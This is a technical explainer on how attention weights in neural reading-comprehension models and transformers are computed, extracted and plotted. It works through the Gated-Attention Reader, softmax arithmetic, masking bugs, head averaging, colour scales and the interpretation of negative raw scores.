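# Reading attention-weight visualisations of neural reader models: what layer-wise maps can and cannot show

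## What is a neural reader, and what is an attention weight?

A neural reader is a neural network that answers a question about a given document. Most neural readers built since 2015 contain a component called attention. For each word, attention scores how well it matches every word of a text, then converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. Researchers often plot these weights as a heatmap, called an attention map, with one text along the rows and another (or the same one) along the columns. They present the map as a picture of how the reader reached its answer. A reader that processes the text repeatedly, once in each layer, produces separate maps for each layer.

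### The reading task

The early readers answered fill-in-the-blank questions, also known as cloze questions. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, made about a million of them from CNN and Daily Mail articles. They took a point from the bullet-point summary published with each article, deleted one name, and asked for the missing name.

*Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network* (Kadlec, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reprints one of the CNN questions. The document reports a fatal crash at a Florida racetrack. The question is a sentence in which officials say the driver "lost control of a ____". The reader has to choose from a list of candidate names that occur in the document, including Lamborghini, Florida, Highway Patrol and Walt Disney World Speedway. The answer is Lamborghini. A typical CNN document has about 760 words and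 about 26 candidates.

A model can sometimes fill such a blank without reading anything. Hermann and colleagues give the headline "Could Saccharin help beat X?", where a program that knows the Daily Mail's habits will say "cancer" whatever the article contains. To block this they replaced every name with an arbitrary marker such as "ent212" and reshuffled the markers each time a question came up. (Papers from these years usually call the question the "query", which is unfortunate, because the word later acquired a different technical meaning.)

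### Tokens, hidden states and the dot product

Software first splits the text into tokens, which were mostly whole words in the readers of 2015 to 2018 and are often word fragments in current language models. A lookup table then gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. At this stage, "control" has the same vector in "lost control" as in "passport control".

A recurrent network adds context by reading the text one token at a time and updating a vector at each step. A second network does the same from the end of the text to the start. Joining the two vectors at a position gives the hidden state for that position. The hidden state at "Lamborghini" therefore holds information about the surrounding words as well as the word itself, even though a map labels its row only "Lamborghini".

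To compare two hidden states, many neural readers compute their dot product by multiplying each number in one by the number in the same position in the other, then adding up the results. The dot product of (2, 1) and (1, 0) is 2, and that of (2, 1) and (0, −1) is −1. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it as a similarity score that can range from minus to plus infinity. "Similarity" is a little loose, because the dot product depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions, and training adjusts the vectors to get answers right. Two words can therefore have a high score without being alike in any way a person would notice.

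### Attention in three steps

Attention of this kind came from machine translation. Earlier translation networks encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector, and their quality dropped sharply on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, instead kept a hidden state for every source word. For each word of the translation, their model scored every source word, turned the scores into weights with a softmax, and took the weighted sum of the hidden states. It computed the scores with a small neural network, but the dot product can also produce them, with less computation.

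Suppose the document token "Lamborghini" has the hidden state (2, 1) and attends over three tokens of the question. The numbers are invented, and real hidden states have hundreds of components.

| Question token | Hidden state | Score (dot product) | Exponential of score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| control | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.389 | 0.844 |
| driver | (−1, 2) | 0 | 1.000 | 0.114 |
| officials | (0, −1) | −1 | 0.368 | 0.042 |

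The third column holds the attention scores. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, here 8.757. This gives the attention weights in the last column. The weights always lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so the weights for "Lamborghini" add up to 1 even if nothing in the question is a good match for it. They depend only on the differences between the scores, so adding 10 to all three scores would not change the weights.

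The weighted sum multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds the results, giving 0.844 × (1, 0) + 0.114 × (−1, 2) + 0.042 × (0, −1), or about (0.73, 0.19). This vector summarises the question for the word "Lamborghini", with most of the weight on "control".

An attention weight has a direction, which is easy to forget when looking at a heatmap. In *Attention-over-Attention Neural Networks for Reading Comprehension*, Cui, Chen and colleagues (2016) put the scores of every document word against every question word into one matrix, then applied softmax once along the rows and once down the columns, which produced two different sets of weights. In the example, the weight from "Lamborghini" to "control" is 0.844. If the document had just one other word, and that word scored 4 with "control", the weight from "control" to "Lamborghini" would be only 0.119, even though both weights come from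 the same score of 2.

The literature uses inconsistent terms. Bahdanau and colleagues call the raw score an "energy", others call it a "logit", and Kadlec and colleagues call it a "weight" before they have normalised it. Hermann and colleagues use "attention score" for the number after softmax. Anyone reading a colour bar therefore has to check whether it shows values from before or after softmax.

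Neural readers use attention weights in two ways. The Attentive Reader of Hermann and colleagues computes a weighted sum of the document's hidden states and compares the result with the possible answers. Kadlec and colleagues instead treat the weight on a document token as the probability that the answer is at that token. They justify this with an example in which a document reports a UFO over a city "in January and again in March", and a question asks when someone saw one. Both months should get equal weight. A weighted sum of the two months' vectors may well be closest to "February", whereas treating the weights as probabilities gives January or March.

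### The Gated-Attention Reader

In *Gated-Attention Readers for Text Comprehension* (2016), Dhingra, Liu and colleagues combined blending and pointing in one model, the Gated-Attention Reader (GA Reader). It blends over the question in its early layers and points at the document in its last layer.

The published version has three layers. In each of them a two-way recurrent network runs over the document and produces a hidden state dᵢ for every document token i. Another runs over the question, and its hidden states, set side by side as columns, make up a matrix Q. Each document token then attends over the question. In the paper's numbering:

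αᵢ = softmax(Qᵀdᵢ)  (5)

The expression Qᵀdᵢ is shorthand for the dot products of dᵢ with every question token in turn, so αᵢ is a list of weights like the last column of the table. The weighted sum, which has no number in the paper, is

q̃ᵢ = Qαᵢ

and this gives every document token a question vector of its own. The model then multiplies the token's hidden state by that vector, element by element:

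xᵢ = dᵢ ⊙ q̃ᵢ  (6)

With the numbers from the table, (2, 1) ⊙ (0.73, 0.19) is about (1.46, 0.19). The first component keeps roughly three quarters of its size and the second a fifth. This multiplication is the gate in the model's name, and Dhingra and colleagues think of it as a filter that removes whatever in the token's hidden state is irrelevant to the question. They also tried adding the two vectors or joining them end to end, but multiplication gave the best accuracy.

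The next layer takes the filtered vectors xᵢ as its document input. Each layer's question network starts again from the original word vectors, so the question is not refined from layer to layer.

The last layer has no gate. Write b for the question's hidden state at the position of the blank, and D for the matrix of the document's hidden states in that layer. Then

s = softmax(bᵀD)  (7)

assigns a probability to every token in the document. A candidate may occur several times, so the model adds up the probabilities at all its positions:

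Pr(c | document, question) ∝ Σ sᵢ, over the positions i where a token of candidate c occurs  (8)

The sign ∝ means that the model rescales the sums to total 1 over all candidates. Suppose "Lamborghini" occurs three times, with probabilities 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and the speedway occurs once, with 0.25. The sums are 0.45 and 0.25, which would rescale to 0.64 and 0.36 if these were the only candidates. The model chooses Lamborghini even though the speedway has the highest single probability, so the brightest cell in a map of the last layer need not belong to the answer. Kadlec and colleagues had introduced this summing, and a GA Reader with a single layer is equivalent to their model.

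The weights from equation 7 determine the answer much more directly than those from equation 5. The equation 7 weights become the answer after only an addition and a rescaling, whereas the equation 5 weights pass through a sum, a multiplication and at least one more recurrent network before they can affect it. Every document token also gets a full set of equation 5 weights, even if it has nothing to do with the question.

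### What changes in a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) dropped the recurrent networks and built the hidden states from attention instead. Its model, the transformer, is now the standard design for language models. For a reader of maps, its main novelty is self-attention, which links words within the same text. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". To build the next layer's vector for "it", the model draws on the vectors of the other words, most heavily on those of "chicken" and "road".

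In the GA Reader, the same question vectors determine the scores and go into the weighted sum. A transformer separates the roles. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query belongs to the token that is attending, the key is what other tokens' queries match against, and the value is what the token contributes to the sum:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ

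outputᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼvⱼ, over all positions j

Here αᵢⱼ is the softmax of the scores for token i, and dₖ is the number of components in a query or key. A large weight on a token with a small value vector changes the output very little, but a plot of the weights does not show the value vectors.

Dividing by √dₖ keeps the softmax weights from becoming too extreme. Vaswani and colleagues reason that if the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ. With the 64 components they used, the scores would have a standard deviation of 8. Two tokens with scores of 8 and 0 would get weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003. At such extremes, small changes in the scores hardly change the weights, so the gradients used in training become very small. After the division, the scores are 1 and 0 and the weights are 0.73 and 0.27.

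Each layer also runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer and six layers in the half that processes the input text, so that half produces 48 maps for one sentence. The layer joins the heads' outputs and multiplies them by one more matrix.

A residual connection adds the result to the token's old vector. A further small network, which works on each position separately, then adds its output in the same way. The old vector therefore remains part of the sum in a transformer whatever the attention weights are, whereas multiplication in the GA Reader can reduce a component of a token's hidden state to zero.

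Language models that write from left to right also apply a mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so softmax gives it a weight of exactly 0. If the prompt puts the document before the question, the question's tokens can attend to the document, but not the reverse. With this order, these models have no counterpart to the map that equation 5 gives for the GA Reader.

Such language models now do the reader's job, and researchers still call them readers. *Inferential Question Answering* (2026) uses three, with roughly one, four and eight billion parameters, to read retrieved passages. They were chosen after a check that none could answer the questions from memory, the same concern that led Hermann and colleagues to scramble the names. *Listen-to-Reason* (2026) tests 26 readers, most of which choose among lettered options. Each letter's score is its log-probability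 given the context and the question, plus a tenth of its log-probability without the context, and the highest score wins. In both papers the answer comes from the model's predictions over its vocabulary. No attention map in a language model is itself the distribution over answers, whereas the GA Reader's last map nearly is.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Researchers have hoped to use attention as an explanation since these models were first built. Hermann and colleagues wrote that it allowed them to visualise a model's inference process, and Vaswani and colleagues mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that people with such hopes tend to confuse two properties. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model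 arrived at its output.

An explanation can be useful or convincing without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users will make better decisions because they learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, yet the highlights have no connection to how the model decided. An unfaithful explanation could do real damage in a courtroom, where a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may mistake a convincing explanation for the model's actual grounds.

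A map that highlights a link between "Lamborghini" and "lost control" is plausible, since a person would connect the same words. It may also be faithful, but looking at it cannot settle that. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from any evaluation of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They want a heatmap treated as a claim about which parts of the input mattered more than others. Such a claim needs a test on the model, such as deleting the highlighted words to see whether the answer changes. They apply this to attention as well, although some researchers had regarded it as inherently interpretable.

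Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to pass every such test. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so there will always be some input on which it does not match that process. They would rather measure faithfulness as a matter of degree, for a particular model and task, or even for a single input.

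## How are attention weights taken out of each layer and drawn?

Researchers draw attention maps in much the same way for every reader model. They run one example through the trained model, save the attention weights at each layer, label the rows and columns with tokens, choose which rows to show and which colours to use, and draw the map. A mistake in the code that saves the weights can produce a wrong map that looks normal. Even when the weights are correct, they can give quite different impressions depending on how they are drawn.

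### Saving the weights from a recurrent reader

For the three-layer GA Reader, the programmer saves two matrices and one vector. The matrices hold the equation 5 weights of the first two layers, with a row for each document token and a column for each question token. The vector holds the last layer's probabilities from equation 7. The network already computes all three, so a few lines of code can return them along with the answer. Dropout, which zeroes random parts of the network during training, has to be off, or the map will change on every run.

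One of the maps by Dhingra and colleagues uses a question from Who Did What, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about news articles in which the missing name is always a person's. The answer is Timothy Geithner, then US Treasury secretary. The left and middle panels show layers 1 and 2, with candidates along the rows and the words of the question along the columns. The right panel shows the final layer. The attention changes direction between the middle and right panels, although all three look like stages of one process. In the left and middle panels, the candidates attend to the question, and the weights from each mention of a candidate sum to 1 across the question. In the right panel, the blank attends to the document, and the weights sum to 1 over all the document's tokens, including those that the panel leaves out.

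### Saving the weights from a transformer

BertViz, a free tool for drawing attention maps, includes an example that runs "The cat sat on the mat" through BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. The tokeniser adds a marker at each end of the sentence, which makes eight tokens. The programmer loads the model with the setting `output_attentions=True`, runs it, takes the weights from the results, and converts the token numbers back into words for labels.

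Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, a documentation page for the company's transformers library, gives the format. The model returns one array for each layer, containing weights after softmax, with the shape

batch size × heads × positions × positions

The batch size is the number of texts in the run, here one. BERT-Base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so stacking the layers gives 12 × 12 × 8 × 8 numbers, or 144 maps of 64 cells. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019), which introduced BertViz, notes that BERT-Large has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so it produces 384 maps for every input. If the programmer doesn't request the weights, that part of the output is empty.

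In these arrays, the rows belong to the tokens that attend and the columns to the tokens that receive attention. Some transformers have separate parts for reading a source text and writing a new one, and cross-attention links the new text to the source. For cross-attention, Inseq, another library that extracts attention weights, documents a different order, with the source positions first. Summing the weights along each axis shows which order an array uses, because the weights sum to 1 over the tokens that receive attention.

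Extracting the weights is also more complicated when a reader writes its answer token by token. In *What is the dimensionality of output_attentions?*, a user on Hugging Face's forum asks why GPT-2 returned a list of lists of arrays when the documentation described a single list. The outer list has one entry for each generated token. The first entry covers the whole prompt, and its last row shows the attention at the position from which the model predicts the first answer token. Later entries usually have only one row, for the newest token.

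### Why fast attention code does not return the weights

In normal use, current libraries avoid storing the attention matrix. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* (2026 documentation) explains that basic attention code builds the full matrix in memory, which slows the model down. Faster versions such as FlashAttention-2 process the text in small blocks that fit in the chip's fastest memory. Programmers call such code "fused" because it combines the scoring, the softmax and the weighted sum in one operation.

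The earlier "Lamborghini" example shows how a program can get the weighted sum without ever having the weights. It starts with "control" and multiplies the hidden state (1, 0) by the exponential of its score, 7.389, which gives (7.389, 0). For "driver" it adds 1.000 × (−1, 2), which makes (6.389, 2). For "officials" it adds 0.368 × (0, −1), which makes (6.389, 1.632). Meanwhile it keeps a running total of the exponentials, which ends at 8.757. Dividing the vector by that total gives (0.73, 0.19), the same result as before. The program never calculated 0.844, 0.114 or 0.042, so it has no weights to return. (Real implementations also rescale as they go, so that the exponentials don't become too large.)

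To get a map, the programmer has to go back to the slow code. In the transformers library, this means loading the model with `attn_implementation="eager"`. PyTorch's *MultiheadAttention*, a standard building block for transformers, uses the slow code by default, and its documentation recommends `need_weights=False` for speed. The memory needed to store the maps grows with the square of the text's length. For 512 tokens, BERT-Large's 384 maps contain about 100 million weights, or 400 megabytes at four bytes each. A model with as many layers and heads would produce about 15 terabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. For long documents, it makes sense to save only a few layers or a few rows.

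### A map of the wrong calculation

Switching between the two kinds of code has produced maps that were wrong but looked plausible. In *Why are Llama2 attention weights not lower triangular?*, a forum user ran the words "Cats chase dogs" through Llama 2, a language model from Meta that reads from left to right, and printed the weights of the first head in the first layer. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row should have been a 1 followed by zeros, but it began 0.35, 0.20, 0.04, with nearly two thirds of its weight on later tokens.

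The fast code internally applies the mask that hides later words, so the library had not prepared a separate one. Requesting the weights then switched the model to the slow code, which ran without any mask, so the request could change what the model computed. *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True* corrected this in the transformers library for Llama and several other models whose code had copied the same logic, including Gemma and OLMo. It also added tests that the two routes give matching outputs.

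The error also changed the weights in the permitted cells. The second token's weights on the first two tokens were 0.37 each, but would have been about 0.50 each with the mask in place. The rows still summed to 1, so checking the sums would not have caught the problem. For a left-to-right model, the programmer also has to check that every cell above the diagonal is zero.

People who write their own attention function to record the weights can run into a similar problem. Hugging Face warns that if they don't also register a mask function, the library may silently drop the mask. The developer who added this warning, in transformers' *Warn about forgetting attention mask functions*, had lost the mask this way in a project, and remarks that the model then "starts to cheat" by using later words. A mask of floating-point ones and zeros also fails, because the library adds the mask to the scores.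 Adding minus infinity excludes a word, but adding 0 leaves its score unchanged.

Empty results are less likely to mislead, because they can't be plotted. For example, version 5 of the transformers library stopped returning attention weights for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned* addressed the problem.

### Choosing and merging rows

A full map of a news article has hundreds of rows, so authors usually show only the rows for the candidates. Dhingra and colleagues did this, as did Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues (2018) in *Dependent Gated Reading for Cloze-Style Question Answering*, which compares the GA Reader with an extension in which the document also influences how the model reads the question. Leaving out the other rows removes a useful comparison. Suppose the row for "Lamborghini" has a dark cell at "control". If the rows for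 "the" and "Tuesday" have the same dark cell, then "control" gets attention from everything, and the cell is not evidence of a particular link to Lamborghini. Including a few non-candidate rows would let readers check for this.

Most candidates occur more than once, so whoever draws the map has to decide how to merge their rows. Suppose "Lamborghini" has three mentions, each with a weight of 0.2 on "control", and "Florida" has one mention with a weight of 0.5. Summing gives Lamborghini 0.6 and Florida 0.5, so Lamborghini gets the darker cell. Averaging gives them 0.2 and 0.5, so Florida gets the darker cell. Summing makes sense in the last layer of the GA Reader because the model adds up the probabilities of all mentions of a candidate there (equation 8). The earlier layers don't add mentions together, so summing in those layers overstates the attention weights of frequent names.

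The same question arises for single words in transformers, because a tokeniser may split "Lamborghini" into three pieces. If another token gives these pieces weights of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.25, the whole word receives 0.40. Averaging would give 0.13 and make the word look less important than an unsplit word with 0.20, so the pieces' columns should be summed. Their rows are better averaged, because each row sums to 1 and the average of the three still does.

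### Averaging the heads

A common way to reduce the number of maps is to average the heads in a layer. In an invented example with two heads and a two-word text, each word attends mostly to itself in head A and mostly to the other word in head B.

| Attention from → to | Head A | Head B | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| driver → driver | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| driver → car | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
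| car → driver | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| car → car | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Averaging the two heads gives a flat map, which would look the same if both spread their attention evenly, even though each is about as selective as a head can be. Taking the maximum also hides this selectivity, because the map is dark all over.

The model never computes this average. The learned matrix that combines the heads' outputs can treat what comes from head A quite differently from what comes from head B. Yet PyTorch averages the returned weights over the heads unless the programmer sets `average_attn_weights=False`. Someone who accepts the default will get an averaged map without having decided to make one. (Methods such as attention rollout go further and combine whole layers.)

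### Choosing the colours

The table below puts one small matrix through two colour scales. The weights are again invented. Darkness runs from 0% (white) to 100% (black).

| Attention from → to | Weight | Darkness if black means 1 and white means 0 | Darkness if black means the panel's highest weight and white its lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamborghini → control | 0.36 | 36% | 100% |
| Lamborghini → driver | 0.33 | 33% | 40% |
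| Lamborghini → officials | 0.31 | 31% | 0% |
| Florida → control | 0.32 | 32% | 20% |
| Florida → driver | 0.34 | 34% | 60% |
| Florida → officials | 0.34 | 34% | 60% |

On the first scale, the map is an almost even grey, and a viewer will conclude that this layer weights the words of the question almost equally. On the second, "Lamborghini" appears to attend strongly to "control" and not at all to "officials", although the two weights differ by only 0.05.

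The second scale causes more problems when each layer has its own panel. A layer whose weights run from 0.03 to 0.90 also has one black cell and one white cell, so it looks about as selective as the layer in the table. Comparing layers or models requires the same scale in every panel.

A colour scale from 0 to 1 is not always practical. In a document of 760 tokens, an even spread gives each token a weight of 0.0013, and a token with twenty times that weight still looks white. For this reason, Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Interrogation of Attention-Based Models for Natural Language Inference and Machine Comprehension*, rescaled a reading model's weights after the softmax, using their minimum and maximum. This is a reasonable way to find the highest weights in a paragraph, but viewers can no longer read the original values from the colours.

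Logarithms and clipping also make small weights easier to see. Suppose a row has weights of 0.90, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001. On a plain scale from 0 to 1, the first cell is nearly black and the last two are almost white. On a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 1, the cells are 98%, 65%, 32% and 0% dark, so a token with less than a hundredth of the attention is clearly visible as grey. If the plot instead clips at 0.1, making every cell above that value black, the first two cells are 100% and 90% dark and look almost the same, although one weight is ten times the other.

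### Heatmaps, lines and grids

The main alternative to a heatmap is to show the text twice, side by side, with lines from the tokens on the left to the tokens they attend to on the right. Thicker or stronger lines mean higher weights. Liu and colleagues, whose system offers both displays, find that lines make the strongest links easy to spot but tangle when many weights are high. A heatmap stays legible in that case, but the strongest links take longer to find.

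BertViz's head view draws attention weights as lines, with a different colour for each head, and lets the user switch heads on and off. For models that take a pair of texts, a filter can limit the lines to those from one text to the other. This suits a reader model that takes a question and a document, but the remaining weights for a token may add up to much less than 1. The model view is a grid of thumbnails, with a row for each layer and a column for each head, which helps the user find heads with distinctive patterns to examine closely. A third view shows how individual components of the query and key vectors produce a weight, but it works only with special versions of three older models, because Hugging Face's standard output does not include those vectors. According to BertViz's documentation, attention weights do not necessarily explain a model's predictions directly.

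The system by Liu and colleagues also lets the user change a weight and see the effect on the prediction. In one example, a model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It wrongly predicted that a woman in a green jacket who is drinking tea must be drinking green tea, and its map linked the two occurrences of "green". When the researchers removed that link, the model correctly answered that the second sentence may or may not be true. Five doctoral students each tried the system for half an hour. Most said it helped them identify possible problems with a model, though some thought it gave too little guidance to people who don't know the model well.

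### A long document beside a short question

Heatmaps work poorly for reading tasks because the document is so much longer than the question. If each word gets 4 millimetres, which is about the minimum for readable labels, the heatmap for a typical 760-word CNN document and a 25-word question would be 3 metres tall and 10 centimetres wide. Drawing the weights as lines has the same problem, since 760 tokens on one side must connect to 25 on the other.

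In a transformer the question and the document usually form one text, so each map would have 785 rows and 785 columns. The cells showing attention from the question to the document form a thin strip along one edge, about 3% of the map.

Liu and colleagues shrink the whole document by drawing each sentence as a bar, with a small coloured block for each word. Clicking a bar opens an ordinary heatmap for that sentence. In *A Sentence-Level Visualization of Attention in Large Language Models*, Seo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) go further with SAVIS, a tool that combines the weights between tokens into weights between whole sentences. They report that users did tasks more accurately and found errors faster with SAVIS than with existing tools.

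To get a weight for a whole sentence, a tool can add or average the weights of its words. A sentence of 40 words that receive 0.005 each has a total of 0.20, and a sentence of 5 words that receive 0.02 each has a total of 0.10. The long sentence looks more important if the tool adds the weights, and the short one does if it averages them.

### What a caption must state

A caption first has to name the quantity the map shows, since "attention map" does not always mean a map of attention weights. In *Explaining Explanations*, Escouflaire, Bogaert and colleagues (2026) produced "attention maps" for 1,000 French newspaper articles, but these maps show relevance scores from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which traces a model's output back through its layers and divides it among the input tokens.

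Ghaeini and colleagues explain in their captions that darker cells mean higher attention and that the rows contain "aggregated" attention for the candidates, but not whether they summed or averaged it, or what value the darkest colour represents. They call the attention "normalized", but the equation they refer to defines the raw dot product. The colours could therefore represent weights after a softmax along the rows or down the columns, or raw scores rescaled for the plot.

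A usable caption gives the model and the layer, and for a transformer also the head, or the way the author combined the heads. It says which text attends to which, which rows are missing, how the author merged mentions or word pieces, and what range the colours cover. It should also say how the author chose the example, because anyone with a few hundred maps to pick from can find a striking one. For an invented map of the GA Reader, all this fits in a short paragraph:

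> This map shows attention weights after softmax in layer 1 of 3 of the GA Reader, from candidates (rows) to question words (columns). Rows show the 5 most probable of 26 candidates, each averaged over its mentions, plus 3 random words from the document. Colours run evenly from 0 (white) to 1 (black) in all panels. The example is the first question in the test set.

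## What does a negative or unnormalised weight mean?

Some researchers plot raw attention scores instead of weights, as in the published maps of DR-BiLSTM, a model that compares two sentences. Raw scores can be negative. If the model applies softmax to its scores, the minus sign does not mean that the model ignored a word or counted it against an answer. A few other designs do apply negative weights, and in those the model subtracts something.

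### Where the minus sign comes from

The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so it is negative when the angle is above 90 degrees. In the earlier example, "Lamborghini" (2, 1) and "officials" (0, −1) are about 117 degrees apart, and their score is −1.

Negative scores are common. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that if the components of a query and a key are independent and average zero, their dot product also averages zero. Roughly half the scores in an untrained model will therefore be negative.

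The effect of a negative score depends on the next step of the calculation. Softmax gives the lowest score the smallest weight. *Reorganizing attention-space geometry with expressive attention* (2024) proposes squaring the dot product first, so that a dot product of −3 has the same effect as one of 3. Vectors pointing in opposite directions then match as well as vectors pointing the same way, and vectors at right angles match worst.

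### Adding a constant to a row

As the first "Lamborghini" example showed, adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the softmax weights unchanged. For any number c, the proof takes two lines:

softmax(s + c)ⱼ = exp(sⱼ + c) / Σₖ exp(sₖ + c)

= exp(c) exp(sⱼ) / (exp(c) Σₖ exp(sₖ)) = softmax(s)ⱼ

Adding a constant c to every score in a row leaves the softmax weights unchanged, because the factor exp(c) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The ratio of two weights in a row is exp(sⱼ − sₖ), where sⱼ and sₖ are their scores. A score that is higher by 3 therefore gets about 20 times the weight, whether the two scores are 2 and −1 or −1 and −4.

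Subtracting 3 from each of the "Lamborghini" scores in the earlier example (2, 0 and −1) gives −1, −3 and −4. A new row for "Florida" has scores of 5, 4.9 and 4.8.

| Attention from → to | Raw score | Softmax along the row | Softmax down the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamborghini → control | −1 | 0.84 | 0.002 |
| Lamborghini → driver | −3 | 0.11 | 0.0004 |
| Lamborghini → officials | −4 | 0.04 | 0.0002 |
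| Florida → control | 5 | 0.37 | 0.998 |
| Florida → driver | 4.9 | 0.33 | 0.9996 |
| Florida → officials | 4.8 | 0.30 | 0.9998 |

In a map of the raw scores where darker means higher, every cell in the Florida row is darker than any cell in the Lamborghini row. But Florida's attention is spread almost evenly over the three words, and the largest row weight, 0.84, belongs to a cell with a negative score.

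Many transformers shift rows in this way by adding a learned vector b, called the key bias, to every key. The score becomes q · (k + b) = q · k + q · b, and the second term is the same for every token in the row. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, replaced all the key biases in four pretrained language models with zeros, ones, tens or random numbers between −5 and 5. They ran 100 sentences from Wikipedia's article on machine learning through each model before and after. No number in the final hidden states changed by more than 0.0001, a difference they attribute to rounding. Similar changes to the query biases, which do affect the weights, changed some of these numbers by as much as 100.

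Namazifar and colleagues randomised the key biases of a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, and its accuracy stayed at 96.44%. When they randomised its query biases instead, accuracy fell to 70.07%. Two copies of a model can therefore give the same answers even though their raw-score maps differ in every cell.

Even for a single model, the raw scores depend on where in the code the programmer saves them. Software often subtracts the largest score in a row before taking exponentials. *Pretraining Transformers with Quantized Softmax in Attention* (2026) defines its scores this way, so the highest in each row is 0 and a map of them has no positive cells. *SageAttention* (2024), a method for faster attention, subtracts the average key from every key before rounding the numbers to eight bits. Each row of scores then averages zero, so a map of them has both positive and negative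 cells. The attention weights are the same in both cases, apart from rounding.

BertViz's view of individual query and key components colours values by sign, blue for positive and orange for negative. It shows the softmax result beside the dot product, so a user can see that a negative score may still have the largest weight in its row.

### One matrix, two directions

The table's last column normalises the same scores over the document's words instead of the question's, so its first cell is the weight from "control" to "Lamborghini", which is only 0.002.

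Some readers use both directions. Like Cui and colleagues, Ghaeini and colleagues apply softmax to one matrix of scores twice. In their Dependent Gated Reader (DGR), where eᵢⱼ is the score for document token i and question token j, the weights are:

weight from i to j = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ), summing over the question

weight from j to i = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eₖⱼ), summing over the document

The first set of weights summarises the question for each document token, and the second summarises the document for each question token. ESIM, a 2017 model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, also normalises a single matrix in both directions. For such a model, "normalised attention" could refer to either column of the table unless the caption names the axis.

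In these two-way models, adding a constant to one row of scores can also change the weights. Adding 10 to all of Lamborghini's scores leaves its row weights unchanged but raises the "control"-to-"Lamborghini" weight from 0.002 to 0.98. A row's overall level therefore affects what DGR computes, through the column softmax. Only a constant added to the entire matrix leaves the weights in both directions unchanged. The GA Reader's early layers use only the row direction, so a row's overall level has no effect there.

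Even in DGR, a score's minus sign has no meaning by itself. Adding 100 to every entry in the matrix would make all the scores in the example positive without changing either set of weights.

### Long vectors and centred rows

Doubling the length of a query vector doubles every score in its row. Florida's scores would rise to 10, 9.8 and 9.6, so its row would look about twice as dark on a raw-score map. Its weights would barely change, from 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 to 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27.

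Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, removes this baseline by subtracting each row's average score from the scores in that row. Lee says a long query produces high dot products with all keys, but this is true only when the scores are mostly positive, because a longer query makes negative scores more negative. Subtracting the row's average removes the shift in either case.

The centred scores for "Lamborghini" are 1.67, −0.33 and −1.33, and those for "Florida" are 0.1, 0 and −0.1. In a map of these scores, the darkest cell is "Lamborghini → control", which also has the largest row weight, and Florida's row is nearly uniform. Applying softmax to the centred scores gives the same weights as before.

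Centring keeps the differences within a row, which matter. *Rectifying Magnitude Neglect in Linear Attention* (2025) reports that rescaling every query to the same length made softmax attention much smoother and removed its concentration on nearby positions. Query length can therefore control how selective a head is, and a plotting method should not erase its effect.

Lee shows that a centred score is the logarithm of the ratio between a token's weight and the geometric mean of the weights in its row (for n weights, the nth root of their product). A score of zero therefore means that the token's weight equals this mean, and a negative score means that it is smaller. For "Lamborghini", the geometric mean is 0.16. The weight on "control" is 5.3 times that, so its centred score is the logarithm of 5.3, or 1.67.

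A programmer can use the same relation to recover the centred scores from the weights that the transformers library returns, by taking the logarithm of each weight and subtracting the row's average logarithm. This fails if a weight has rounded to zero, since zero has no logarithm. In a model that reads from left to right, the average should cover only the tokens that the row's token can attend to.

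Lee's main illustration shows one head in the fifth layer of LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small language model, processing 256 tokens of Dickens. The centred score for the first token averages about 6.1 over all rows, and the score for a token attending to itself averages about 1.5. The first token, shown as a bright first column, is an attention sink, a position that receives much attention while contributing little content.

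Converting such scores back into weights shows how strong the contrast is. Suppose the last of the 256 rows has a score of 6.1 at the first token, 1.5 at its own token and equal scores everywhere else. The first token then gets 64% of the attention, the row's own token 0.6%, and each of the others 0.14%. Like a logarithmic colour scale, a centred map makes even the 0.6% easy to see. But a positive score can still mean very little attention. In this row, any token with a score between 0 and about 1 would get less than an even share, because a score of 0 corresponds to the geometric mean of the weights, which is well below their ordinary average.

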